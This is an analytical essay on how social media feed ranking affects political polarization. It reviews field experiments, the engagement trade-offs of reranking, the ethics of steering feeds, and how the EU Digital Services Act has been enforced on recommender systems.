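In an experiment reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy offered people opposing news without paying them to read it. Levy recruited American Facebook users through advertisements in early 2018 and randomly invited some to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group got no invitation. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts appeared.

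Levy reports that 48% of people invited to follow the other side's outlets subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets on their own side. About two months later, 17,130 participants with a political leaning answered a final survey. Affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered like-minded ones, and the thermometer gap was 0.58 points smaller. For those who subscribed, Levy estimates reductions of 0.06 standard deviations and 0.96 points.

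The outlets' slant had no detectable effect on opinions about current issues, and there was no sign of a backlash. Most of the change came from warmer feelings toward the other party. Participants did not learn noticeably more facts or come to see the other party as less extreme. Levy suggests that they understood its arguments better without finding them convincing.

The main comparison is between opposing and like-minded news, so the smaller gap could mean that opposing news narrowed it or that like-minded news widened it. A comparison with the control group suggests that opposing news narrowed it. But people in the control group were more likely to answer the final survey, which makes this second comparison less reliable.

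Facebook's algorithm also weakened the treatment. In the first two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw 31 more posts from them than the control group did, while people offered like-minded outlets saw 64 more. Lower subscription rates and less time on Facebook explain part of this difference, but the algorithm was the largest cause.

Levy estimates that if opposing outlets supplied half of the partisan news in people's feeds, up from 17%, the thermometer gap would shrink by 3.94 points. That is more than twice the reduction Stray and colleagues achieved. But Levy assumes that every added percentage point has the same effect, 0.12 points, and relies on data from the small group who had installed tracking software. The estimate also doesn't account for people who might leave for another platform.

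### Strangers with something in common

In *Reducing opinion polarization*, Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021) tested whether an opponent is more persuasive when reader and writer share nonpolitical interests. They collected 158 essays by ordinary Americans for or against government redistribution of wealth. About six months later, in February 2020, they matched each of 1,068 new participants with one of the writers, randomizing whether the two agreed about redistribution and whether they had much or little in common, such as a hometown or a favorite musician. Participants saw a profile of their match and then read the essay.

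The average gap between reader and writer shrank slightly, mainly because people moved toward writers who disagreed with them. Even participants with strong views became more moderate after reading an opposing essay. The gap shrank most when reader and writer had started 15 to 20 points apart on a 54-point scale, whereas averaging predicts that the most distant writers have the largest effect. This pattern looks more like bounded confidence, although the mix of agreeing and disagreeing pairs also changed with distance.

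Readers who felt closer to the writer were more likely to move toward the writer's view. Balietti and colleagues report a probability of roughly 41% for people who felt very close and 22% for people who felt no closeness, a relative difference of 86%. This is only an association, because the researchers assigned how much people had in common, not how close they felt. Readers who are generally open to others may both feel closer and change their minds more easily.

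Opposing essays also made readers feel less close to the writer, and this drop was much larger than the increase after an essay they agreed with. People can apparently accept part of an argument and still like its author less for making it. The essays were civil and nobody could reply, so a real thread might reduce closeness more.

Live conversation may work better. *Opinion dynamics* describes a British experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which people discussed immigration policy over Zoom with little steering. Affective polarization fell after discussions in politically mixed groups but rose in like-minded groups, where opinions also became more extreme.

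### Why the results differ

No later experiment has exactly repeated Bail and colleagues' design, but larger studies have not found the same backfire. Levy's participants did not change their political opinions in either direction, and neither did Facebook users who saw fewer like-minded sources in 2020. Bail and colleagues note that two studies had failed to replicate earlier claims that factual corrections backfire. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock concluded in 2018 that such backlash is uncommon. The shift among Republicans may still have been real, but it is poor evidence that opposing views generally repel people.

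| Experiment | Whose views people saw | Effect on opinions | Effect on feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Prominent accounts, for payment | Republicans moved right | Not a main outcome |
| Levy | News outlets they chose to follow | None detected | Slightly warmer toward the other party |
| Balietti and colleagues | A stranger who wrote one essay | Moved toward the writer | Less close to opposing writers |

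The speaker probably matters. Senators tweet partly to rally their own side, whereas the essay writers were asked to imagine persuading a friend. Choosing what to see may matter as much. People who expected an outlet to infuriate them could decline Levy's invitation, but Bail and colleagues' participants agreed to follow the account before they knew what it would post. Stray and colleagues' stereotype-challenging ranker had no significant effect, even though it relied partly on the idea that readers might more easily accept criticism from their own side.

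Tone is probably also a cause, though none of the three experiments varied it. The trial in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* shifted feelings by changing the amount of hostile content, but it did not separately vary how many posts came from each side. No feed experiment has yet shown that civil posts from the other side help while hostile ones do harm.

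Party differences are also less stable than the Twitter result suggests. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), critical comments under Facebook-style posts made Democrats angrier and less curious than they made Republicans. In the accompanying test on Facebook, such comments drew more clicks in some areas, but not clearly in progressive ones.

The studies also measured different outcomes, and opinions and feelings may not change together. In Levy's experiment, feelings improved but opinions did not change, so the network planners' indices, which measure only opinions, would show no benefit. The same indices would rate Balietti and colleagues' experiment a success, even though readers felt less close to their opponents.

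### What a timeline optimizer should assume

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm favors controversial topics because it prioritizes posts whose authors disagree most with the reader. Under Araújo's rule, readers ignore or recoil from those posts. The algorithm also can't identify opponents who write civilly or share a reader's interests.

Like Bail and colleagues' participants, its users would see opposing posts they had not asked for, but nobody would pay them to keep reading. Many would probably scroll past, so the posts would be more likely to have no effect than to backfire.

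The method could still work if some readers are repelled by opposing posts. Suppose some readers follow the averaging rule in the first table and the rest follow the repulsion rule, in the same proportion on both sides. Raising opposing posts from 10% to 20% then lowers polarization as long as at least 39% of readers average. The real proportion and the strength of each response are unknown, so a platform that applied the optimizer to everyone would be relying on guesses about both.

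A more cautious version could keep the same algorithm but set each user's limits so that the feed can't show more of topics whose authors hold opinions far from the user's. The calculation would stay convex, but most of the modeled benefit would disappear because it depends on the squared gap between the author's and reader's opinions. An author 0.3 away from the reader contributes only about an eleventh as much as one 1.0 away.

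### A direct test

An experiment could settle much of this by replacing the same number of like-minded political posts in every altered feed, say 10% of the feed, with different material. Participants would need feeds with enough of these posts to replace. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups.

| Group | Replacement for the like-minded posts |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
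| Less politics | Posts about other subjects |
| Optimizer | Opposing posts by prominent accounts, on topics the optimizer chooses |
| Civil opponents | Civil opposing posts by prominent accounts, on the same topics |
| Civil peers | Civil opposing posts by ordinary users who share the reader's interests, on the same topics |

The second group shows the effect of removing like-minded posts. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of opposing views, except that the third group also sees more politics. Comparing the third and fourth shows the effect of tone, and comparing the fourth and fifth shows the effect of who is speaking.

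Within the last three groups, the researchers should also randomly vary how far the authors' opinions are from the reader's. They could then plot each reader's change of opinion against that distance. Averaging predicts a line that keeps rising, bounded confidence predicts one that drops to zero, and repulsion predicts one that turns negative. The results would give the optimizers a measured rule of influence in place of the assumed one.

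Participants would take surveys before the trial, after two months, and a month after the ordinary feed returned. Each survey would include questions about the topics in the altered posts and a separate thermometer rating for each party.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. A trial needs about 21,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, as in Stray and colleagues' trial. If people's answers before and after the trial correlate at 0.8, about 7,800 per group would be enough, or 39,000 in all. Stray and colleagues had between 1,312 and 1,444 people in each altered group. The difference in effect between two kinds of opposing posts is likely to be even smaller, so only a platform, or researchers working with one, could run the full version.

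## How much intervention, and at what cost?

The experiment proposed above would replace 10% of each feed, but a platform could choose 2% or 40% instead. Researchers have set such limits in different units, so it is hard to tell which study changed feeds the most.

### What each budget limits

| Budget | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New connections (k) | How many pairs of users the platform connects | How often the new contacts post, and about what |
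| Total weight moved (ε) | The overall change in who influences whom | Whose feeds change the most |
| Per-topic limit (θ) | The change in each topic's share of a timeline | The total change, if a user has many topics |
| Share of slots | How many posts the platform may add or replace | Which posts it picks and where it puts them |
| Weight on a societal score (λ) | How much predicted engagement the platform gives up for each point of societal score | How many posts move |

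A share of feed slots is the easiest budget for an operator to audit. In Stray and colleagues' Add News ranker, news could make up at most 15% of the resulting feed, so the ranker could add no more than 8 posts to a batch of 50. If the server marks each post it inserts, an auditor only has to count the marks. New connections are also easy to count, once the operator decides whether to include suggestions that users ignore.

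To check a per-topic limit, the operator would have to store the feed each user would otherwise have seen, then sort both versions into topics. The result could depend on which topic classifier the operator uses. Total weight is the hardest to audit, because a platform records how often Anna sees Ben's posts but not how much those posts influence her.

An operator can read λ from the system's settings but can learn little from it about how much a feed has changed. Suppose a hostile post has a societal score of −0.5 and a neutral post has one of 0. At λ = 0.1, the hostile post loses 0.05 points. It drops below the neutral post if its engagement score was 0.02 higher, but stays above it if its engagement score was 0.20 higher. To measure the change, the operator would have to rank the same posts again with λ set to 0 and compare the two lists.

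Two of Stray and colleagues' rankers had no engagement term, which is equivalent to an infinite λ. They sorted each batch purely by the qualities of the posts, and moved posts by an average of 30% of the batch's length. A random shuffle would move them by about 33%, so these rankers almost entirely discarded the platform's order. The only real limit on the change was that the platform still chose which posts were in each batch.

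Add News inserted new posts without reordering the existing ones. Yet its estimated effect on affective polarization was almost the same as that of the ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones. How much a ranker changes a feed is therefore a poor guide to its effect on polarization.

### Putting a price on lost relevance

With a budget, a platform fixes the allowed change first and then looks for the lowest polarization. It can also set a price on lost relevance and minimize

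polarization + price × lost relevance

Lost relevance could be measured as the percentage fall in predicted engagement. The ranking formula with λ also trades relevance for lower polarization, if the societal score stands in for the latter. It gives up 1/λ units of relevance for each unit of societal score gained, so a higher λ means a smaller loss per unit.

In this example, the two people from the opinion model have innate opinions of +1 and −1, and the weight of their connection equals the share of each person's feed that the other wrote. At a 20% share, polarization is 2/(1 + 2 × 0.2)² = 1.02. The platform replaces the least relevant posts first, so the loss is small at first and grows faster with each further replacement. The losses and prices below are invented.

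| Share of feed from the other person | Polarization | Lost relevance | Total at a price of 0.02 | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.39 | 1% | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 4% | 1.10 | 1.42 | 1.82 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 9% | 0.96 | 1.68 | 2.58 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 16% | 0.94 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.50 |

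Of these six feeds, the 40% feed is best when lost relevance is given the lowest weight, the 20% feed at the middle weight and the 10% feed at the highest. Polarization falls by 0.61 for the first percentage point of relevance lost, but by only 0.013 for each further point lost between the 40% and 50% feeds. If real feeds have a similar curve, a platform could get much of the benefit from a small change.

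A penalty weight of 0.1 leads to the same feed as a rule that relevance may fall by at most 4%. With many users, the two approaches differ. A single penalty weight concentrates the changes in feeds where they reduce relevance the least, whereas an identical limit for everyone applies regardless of these differences. But a single weight might change some users' feeds a great deal, so a platform might also want a cap for each user.

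Deciding how much engagement to give up for a given reduction in polarization is harder than calculating the trade-off curve, because no experiment can determine what that reduction is worth. Zhou and colleagues' timeline optimizer has no term for relevance and relies on θ to keep recommendations acceptable.

The curve also depends on averaging, in which each person's opinion moves toward the opinions they see. If the two people are instead repelled by each other's posts, showing more of those posts increases polarization and reduces relevance, so the best feed has no opposing posts, however much relevance one is willing to give up.

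### Large budgets in a simulation

A simulation from October 2026 suggests that the effect of a budget can reverse as the budget grows. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, language models play 100 users who write posts about remote work and update their opinions after reading one another's. The users start with an average of five connections each. One type of recommender adds 200 connections before the discussion begins, raising the average to nine. The other leaves the network unchanged but shows each post to four extra people. Both favor people who share contacts, and some versions also favor people with similar opinions.

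The researchers then varied these budgets. Larger budgets generally made polarization rise faster, but very large ones sometimes left less polarization at the end than moderate ones. The researchers suggest that the extra exposure brought together users who disagreed. This is plausible because a recommender can be selective only while its budget is small. A user with five connections has 94 other people to reach, and if the platform shows a post to all of them, it can no longer favor like-minded readers.

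However, the budget in this simulation limits how much the platform recommends, and none of the recommenders was designed to reduce polarization, so the result doesn't show that a bigger depolarizing intervention would work better. Based on this result, a platform shouldn't assume that the effect changes linearly between two budgets it has tested.

Even that conclusion is tentative. The researchers did ten separate runs for each budget. In the main experiment, final polarization without recommendations had a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. If the spread is similar at other budgets, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.14 between two of them, which is more than the recommenders' effects of 0.05 to 0.12 in the main experiment.

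The simulated users are realistic in some ways. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post, the share of opposing readers who moved toward the author's opinion fell from 53% to 27%. Formulas that treat opinions only as numbers cannot reproduce this effect. Readers were also most likely to change their minds when the author's opinion differed moderately from their own, much like the participants in Balietti and colleagues' essay experiment.

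But after reading an opposing post, the simulated users moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Experiments with people have found little evidence of such a strong backlash. The instructions to the models probably contributed, because they mention that an opposing post "can provoke resistance". Two of the three models also drifted slightly on average, one against remote work and one in favor of it.

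The simulated users also read every recommended post and remember none of them. Such a simulation is useful for finding effects worth testing on people, but a platform shouldn't use it to decide how much to intervene.

### What reranking did to time spent

Field trials give a better idea than laboratory tests of how much engagement a platform might lose, though the figures are small and not always consistent. In Jia and colleagues' second laboratory test, participants spent 318 seconds on the engagement-ranked feed and 326 seconds on the feed reranked by GPT-4. Reading times varied so widely that, by a rough calculation, the data could not rule out a loss of about 15%, which a company might consider serious.

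The two versions of the study of the X trial differ on how the intervention affected engagement. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in time spent, visits, posts, replies, reshares or likes. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 for the control group, and had a like rate of 4.15%, compared with 4.96%.

In the version published in *Science* in 2025, participants did spend somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes the fall in engagement as slight. A small loss of engagement therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

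Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds, a feed that pushes down hostile political posts might lose engagement mainly because it shows less politics. Replacing those posts with civil political ones could then reduce engagement less than pushing them down.

Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. In that experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and coauthors used a browser extension to hide toxic posts. The result may be compatible with Piccardi and colleagues' finding, because toxic posts are rude, whereas Piccardi and colleagues flagged posts for political attitudes, which a writer can express politely.

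In the larger trial, active time, averaged over the five rankers, fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. If each figure is an average over all participants, total use fell by about 15 seconds a day, or roughly 3% of the eight or nine minutes they spent on the three websites.

Use fell on Facebook and Reddit, though much less than in Meta's chronological-feed experiment. Stray and colleagues' subtitle, which describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement", therefore overstates the result for those two platforms.

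The increase on X is the most surprising result, because one would expect a company's own ranking to keep people on its site the longest. Four of the five rankers seemed to increase use on X, and only Diverse Approval reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

However, some people may have spent more time scrolling because the posts they wanted were harder to find, rather than because they were more satisfied. A software fault kept the researchers from calculating how often people engaged with each post they saw. The extension recorded only desktop use, so it would have missed anyone who switched to the phone app to get the ordinary feed back. Time is also an imperfect guide to revenue, which depends on advertisements.

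### What users thought of the new feeds

Stray and colleagues also asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of these answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, which is small but about the same size as the improvement in affective polarization.

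The decline came mainly from two rankers, Add News at −0.068 and Challenging Stereotypes at −0.064. The researchers suggest that negative news upsets people, that surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and that these rankers may have replaced posts users valued. The last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better, because Add News removed no posts and only pushed existing ones further down.

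Users did not report a significantly worse experience with the ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones. Its estimated effect on polarization was almost the same as that of Add News, so it currently looks like the better choice for a platform that cares about both polarization and user experience, though the estimates are imprecise.

Northwestern University's account of the Bluesky experiment shows that a less hostile feed does not have to be less enjoyable. The redesigned feed may have done well because it was built from posts that were already popular, whereas Add News and Challenging Stereotypes inserted posts from sources the researchers had chosen.

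### When everyone's feed changes

If a platform reranked every feed, people would change what they write and share, which would further change the posts others see. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit, since earlier research found that less polarized users like and share less polarizing content.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that when people's hostility falls by one point, the change in what they post lowers everyone else's hostility by r points, and so on in smaller and smaller rounds. The total effect is then

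direct effect / (1 − r)

If the direct effect is 1.5 points, the total is 1.9 points when r is 0.2 and 3 points when r is 0.5. None of the reranking trials measured r, but Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote. They plan a separate study of how toxic these were, which could at least show whether people write more politely after reading a calmer feed.

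The team's blog post about the trial, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the trial does not directly support either claim.

Professional creators have stronger reasons than ordinary users to adapt to ranking. David Clementson, a communication scholar, argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. In this view, an experiment can find little effect on individual readers even though the algorithm has made the whole supply of posts worse. Milli and colleagues similarly point out that Meta's chronological-feed experiment couldn't capture changes in what people produce.

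The argument is convincing as a criticism of short experiments, but it doesn't establish how large the effect on creators is. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* models a feedback loop in which users' behavior and a post's rank affect each other. In the model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. The size of any such effect on a real platform would depend on how users and creators respond.

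Facebook's 2018 ranking change shows how a platform-wide change can go wrong. The company announced it as "Bringing People Closer Together" and gave more weight to reactions and comments, which it considered deeper forms of engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and reactions, above all the "angry" reaction. They conclude that the change may have favored hostility toward the other side, but they could not see the algorithm and inferred this from which posts drew engagement.

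A ranking that rewards bridging could fail in a similar way. Stray and colleagues planned to use a classifier for nuance, but dropped it after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had rewarded high scores, creators would soon have learned to write longer posts without making them more thoughtful. A trial with a few thousand readers is unlikely to reveal such problems, because hardly any creators have a reason to write for the new ranking.

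Using the Add News ranker for everyone on a platform would also change who gets attention. Its list of 95 outlets could supply up to 15% of all posts shown, leaving less room for other accounts. The trial measured the ranker's effects on readers, but it could not measure how much attention small publishers and local campaigners who were not on the list would lose.

Readers typically adjust to a new ranking within about three months, but nobody knows whether creators adjust as quickly. An operator would therefore have to keep measuring after readers had adjusted, and track what people write as well as what they see. Raising the weight on the societal score in small steps would make it easier to notice a bad classifier before many creators learned to exploit it.

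### The same control in reverse

A system that can lower polarization can also raise it. In the opinion models, an adversary needs the same data as a well-meaning planner and only has to maximize the index instead of minimizing it. Theorists have studied such adversaries, including ones with a limited budget. Finding the most divisive feeds is mathematically harder than finding the least divisive ones, because the index has a single lowest level but can have many separate peaks. However, an adversary could do harm without finding the highest peak.

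With a budget θ of 0.1, the planner could raise Ben's share of Anna's timeline from 3.5% to 5.5%. With the same budget, an adversary could replace all of Anna's right-wing posts with left-wing ones, which would cut Ben's share to 1.5%. A small budget therefore limits both the harm and the benefit, as long as the adversary cannot change it.

Content ranking can also increase polarization. When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts to people's feeds, feelings toward the other party cooled by about as much as they warmed when such posts moved down. The extension added an average of only 11 posts a day, and about five or fewer for half the participants. The researchers had the participants' consent, but someone with access to a platform's ranking system could do the same without it. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* similarly warns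 that its findings could help people design strategies to amplify polarization.

On a platform like Instagram, such a change would take only hours, and outsiders might not notice it because companies usually keep their real weights secret. A platform that adopts a societal score should therefore restrict who can change it and require a second person to approve each change. A system that scores only posts is also safer than one that stores an estimate of each user's political opinions, because an intruder could use those estimates to target people.

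The platform also needs a log of every change to the weights and budgets, with the time and the person responsible. But an insider could leave λ untouched and rewrite the classifier's instructions so that insults counted as constructive. To make that detectable, the log would also have to include each version of the classifier, a sample of the posts it scored, and the order in which users would have seen those posts without the societal score.

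## Who may steer a feed, and under what rules?

An operator may have no right to change a ranking, even if it logs every change. The objections to steering apply even when the platform is secure, the change is small and the experiments went well.

### The case against steering

People can usually recognize persuasion and resist it. A voter who gets a leaflet, for example, knows which party printed it. Users have less chance to resist when a platform moves hostile posts down, because they see a calmer feed and have no reason to wonder why. Most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' trial noticed no effect on their experience. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, takes this to mean that ranking shapes attitudes below conscious awareness.

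Those participants had at least agreed to take part in research. Stray and colleagues also obtained informed consent and approval from a university ethics board, although they did not tell participants which ranking they had. A platform's ordinary users have only accepted its terms of service. Agreeing to a feed that matches their interests does not mean they have agreed to one that changes how they feel about Republicans.

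Lowering disagreement can also protect an injustice. Suppose one person in ten demands equal treatment and holds an opinion of +0.9, while the other nine are mildly opposed at −0.1. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with equal influence in both directions, the average opinion stays at 0, so a planner who brings the group close to consensus moves everyone close to 0. The nine each shift by about 0.1 and the dissenter by about 0.9. The polarization index falls from 0.9 to almost nothing, but the dissenter's innate opinion is still +0.9 and is just no longer expressed. Strikes, boycotts and civil rights marches raise disagreement on purpose, so a planner using this index would count them as harmful.

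The third objection concerns who decides. Voters can remove a government that abuses a public broadcaster, but users who leave a platform lose their contacts and audience while the platform keeps operating. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much political power, compared with 55% for news outlets. A few companies may also end up defining good content. Two of Stray and colleagues' five rankers used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped fund the tests.

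### Is any feed neutral?

Defenders of reranking reply that every feed steers its users, including a chronological one. If a user follows ten accounts, and one posts 20 times a day while the others post once each, that account fills 69% of a chronological feed. Chronological order gives the most space to whoever posts most, even though nobody chose that account as the most important.

Engagement-based ranking also reflects a choice of values. Facebook decided how many likes a reshare was worth and later cut the number. Such choices can affect politics even if nobody intends it. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching on X's algorithm shifted opinions on policy and current news by about four times as many standard deviations as Stray and colleagues' rerankers shifted affective polarization. The comparison is loose because the outcomes differ, but an ordinary feed can apparently influence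 people's politics at least as much as a deliberately prosocial one.

This reply counters the idea that an operator avoids responsibility by leaving the ranking alone, but it doesn't show that all rankings are equally acceptable. Although ranking by date has political side effects, a platform that does so won't keep adjusting the feed until a particular attitude changes. A platform that targets an attitude will, using whatever works, including methods its users would resent. A political target therefore seems to require more justification than a side effect. If engagement weights are a political choice, the companies that like to use this reply should have to defend those weights too.

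A ranking rule can be judged by whether it would still work if every user knew about it. Moving insults down probably would, since people who know about the rule still see fewer insults. If a platform quietly added moderate voices to pull readers toward the center, and readers found out, the change might stop working and they might trust the feed less. The reranking trials did not compare informed users with uninformed ones, although a platform could easily do so.

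### Three aims that people confuse

| Aim | Measure of success | Main moral problem | Evidence that a feed can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move opinions toward the average | A lower polarization index | It treats the average view as the right one | Mostly simulations |
| Reduce hostility | Warmer feelings toward opponents | It can suppress justified anger | Small effects in two field trials |
| Correct false beliefs about opponents | Guesses closer to opponents' real answers | It needs accurate, current facts | No clear effect on beliefs about the other party |

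Moving opinions toward the average is the hardest aim to defend, because the average view is wrong on some questions and there is no reason to prefer it on many others. A platform can try to reduce anger without taking a position on taxes or abortion, though it still has to decide which kinds of anger to discourage.

Correcting false beliefs about the other party is the easiest goal to defend because surveys of that party provide a check that doesn't depend on the operator's politics. But it can conflict with reducing hostility. Democrats and Republicans rated each other very coldly before the 2020 election. If a platform hid every hostile post, its users might come to believe that the other party liked them. An operator who wants users to have accurate beliefs has to leave some real hostility visible.

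Stray and colleagues offer a way to combine these concerns. They describe disagreement and conflict as a basic feature of democracy and not necessarily harmful. In their view, disagreement becomes harmful when it turns into strong loyalty to one's own group and hostility toward the other. Their goal is constructive conflict, in which people can keep opposing each other, and even win, without treating opponents as enemies.

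One post about a police shooting might accuse the mayor of lying about the evidence, while another calls everyone who voted for the mayor scum. A ranking built for constructive conflict would leave the first post where it was and lower the second. Classifiers that penalize emotion may lower both. A ranking that requires approval from both sides may also lower both, since people rarely approve of posts that accuse their own leaders.

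This view also changes what the network planners should minimize. Most of them minimize P + D, which penalizes every difference of opinion between connected people. An operator who wanted constructive conflict would drop D, the disagreement term, as Rácz and Rigobon did for other reasons, and check that political criticism still reaches as many people while hostility falls.

### Who should choose the ranking?

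The simplest arrangement lets the platform decide how to rank posts and requires it to explain its decisions. X published code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the release showed that X had replaced hand-made features with predictions from a model based on Grok, its AI system. As the model learns more of the ranking itself, outsiders can learn less from the code. They would learn more if the platform stated its goals and published the weights and the results of its own tests. Even then, disclosure helps only if users or regulators can act on it.

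The most direct answer to the consent objection is to let users choose their feed. In a 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. Algorithmic feeds therefore look more popular when preferences are weighted by time spent scrolling than when each person counts equally. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) notes that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, and suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. But people who already like the algorithm may use social media more, and a single poll can't distinguish between the two explanations.

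*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and other platforms say users claim in polls to want a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. Some of those users may want to spend less time scrolling, so lower engagement doesn't prove them wrong about what they want. People's choices also depend on the default. When X offered both feeds in 2023, only 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using the chronological one.

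Users who can choose only between chronological and engagement-based feeds can't choose a ranking designed to reduce hostility. Third-party rankers could offer one. Bluesky already lets outsiders build feeds, and Stray and colleagues' server was in effect a third-party ranker that the platforms had not approved. With third-party rankers, a user could pick a feed from a newspaper, a church or a university, and no single company would decide what counts as constructive. The ranker would need a pool of candidate posts, and probably some of the user's reading history, which creates a privacy risk.

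Letting people choose their feed also limits how much a ranking can achieve, because a feed that few people adopt barely changes the average across users. The people who choose a calmer feed are probably the least hostile already. Others may choose partisan rankers, since readers in Burton and colleagues' experiment rated the posts in the most polarizing feed as more insightful. And readers who choose a ranking can't consent for the people whose posts reach fewer readers because of it.

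Public rules apply to everyone and come from elected lawmakers. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that a majority of Americans in both parties want more government rules for these companies. The poll also covered age checks, but supporting those is very different from wanting officials to decide which political posts people see. A government with the power to define constructive speech can label its critics unconstructive, and it benefits directly when protest gets less attention.

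Independent auditors can check whether a platform does what it claims and whether the effects differ between parties, but they can't settle whether the aim was good. It would probably be best for users to decide whether to have a prosocial ranking, competing providers to define it, auditors to test it, and the law to guarantee choice and access without prescribing a political result.

### Europe

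The European Union's Digital Services Act, or DSA, comes closest to this mixture. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. Platforms that offer several options must let users select and change their preferred one directly and easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone wants. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

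Users won their clearest victory through a private lawsuit. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta after it refused the group's request to respect people's choice of chronological feeds and comments. Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the profiled feed when they moved around the app or reopened it. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains that the Amsterdam District Court ruled this an illegal "dark pattern", or manipulative design, on October 2, 2025. The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choice last, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026).

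Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026 but appealed. One working day before the hearing, it dropped all its substantive objections, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), which won again in March. The appeal court also doubled the potential penalty to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) uses the case to illustrate how a platform can defeat a legal right by tiring people out. A user who has to make the same choice at every visit will eventually stop making it. EU DisinfoLab's *David vs Goliath in the DSA era* adds that the group sued because the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, had not acted.

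A feed without profiling need not be chronological. TikTok said in 2023 that its European version would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. That could worsen polarization. Brady and colleagues found that on Bluesky, ranking by popularity contributed more toxic political content to the feed than matching posts to a user's history did, and Article 38 allows a platform to keep the first and drop the second.

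The Commission's own cases have mostly concerned other harms.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Paid checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | €120 million fine |
| January 2026 | X | Risks from its recommender system, including the switch to Grok | Extended investigation |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design, including personalized recommendations | Findings against Instagram and Facebook |
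| November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Preliminary findings |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

The fine on X was the first under the DSA. One of its three grounds is directly relevant to feed research. Pingen notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms forbade independent collection of public data and that its formal access procedures created further obstacles.

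The investigation into X's recommender is the case most likely to address political ranking. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the extension of the investigation, and SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains that the extension covers all the systemic risks in the DSA. These include risks to civic discourse, but the Commission has not yet said that X's ranking harms civic discourse.

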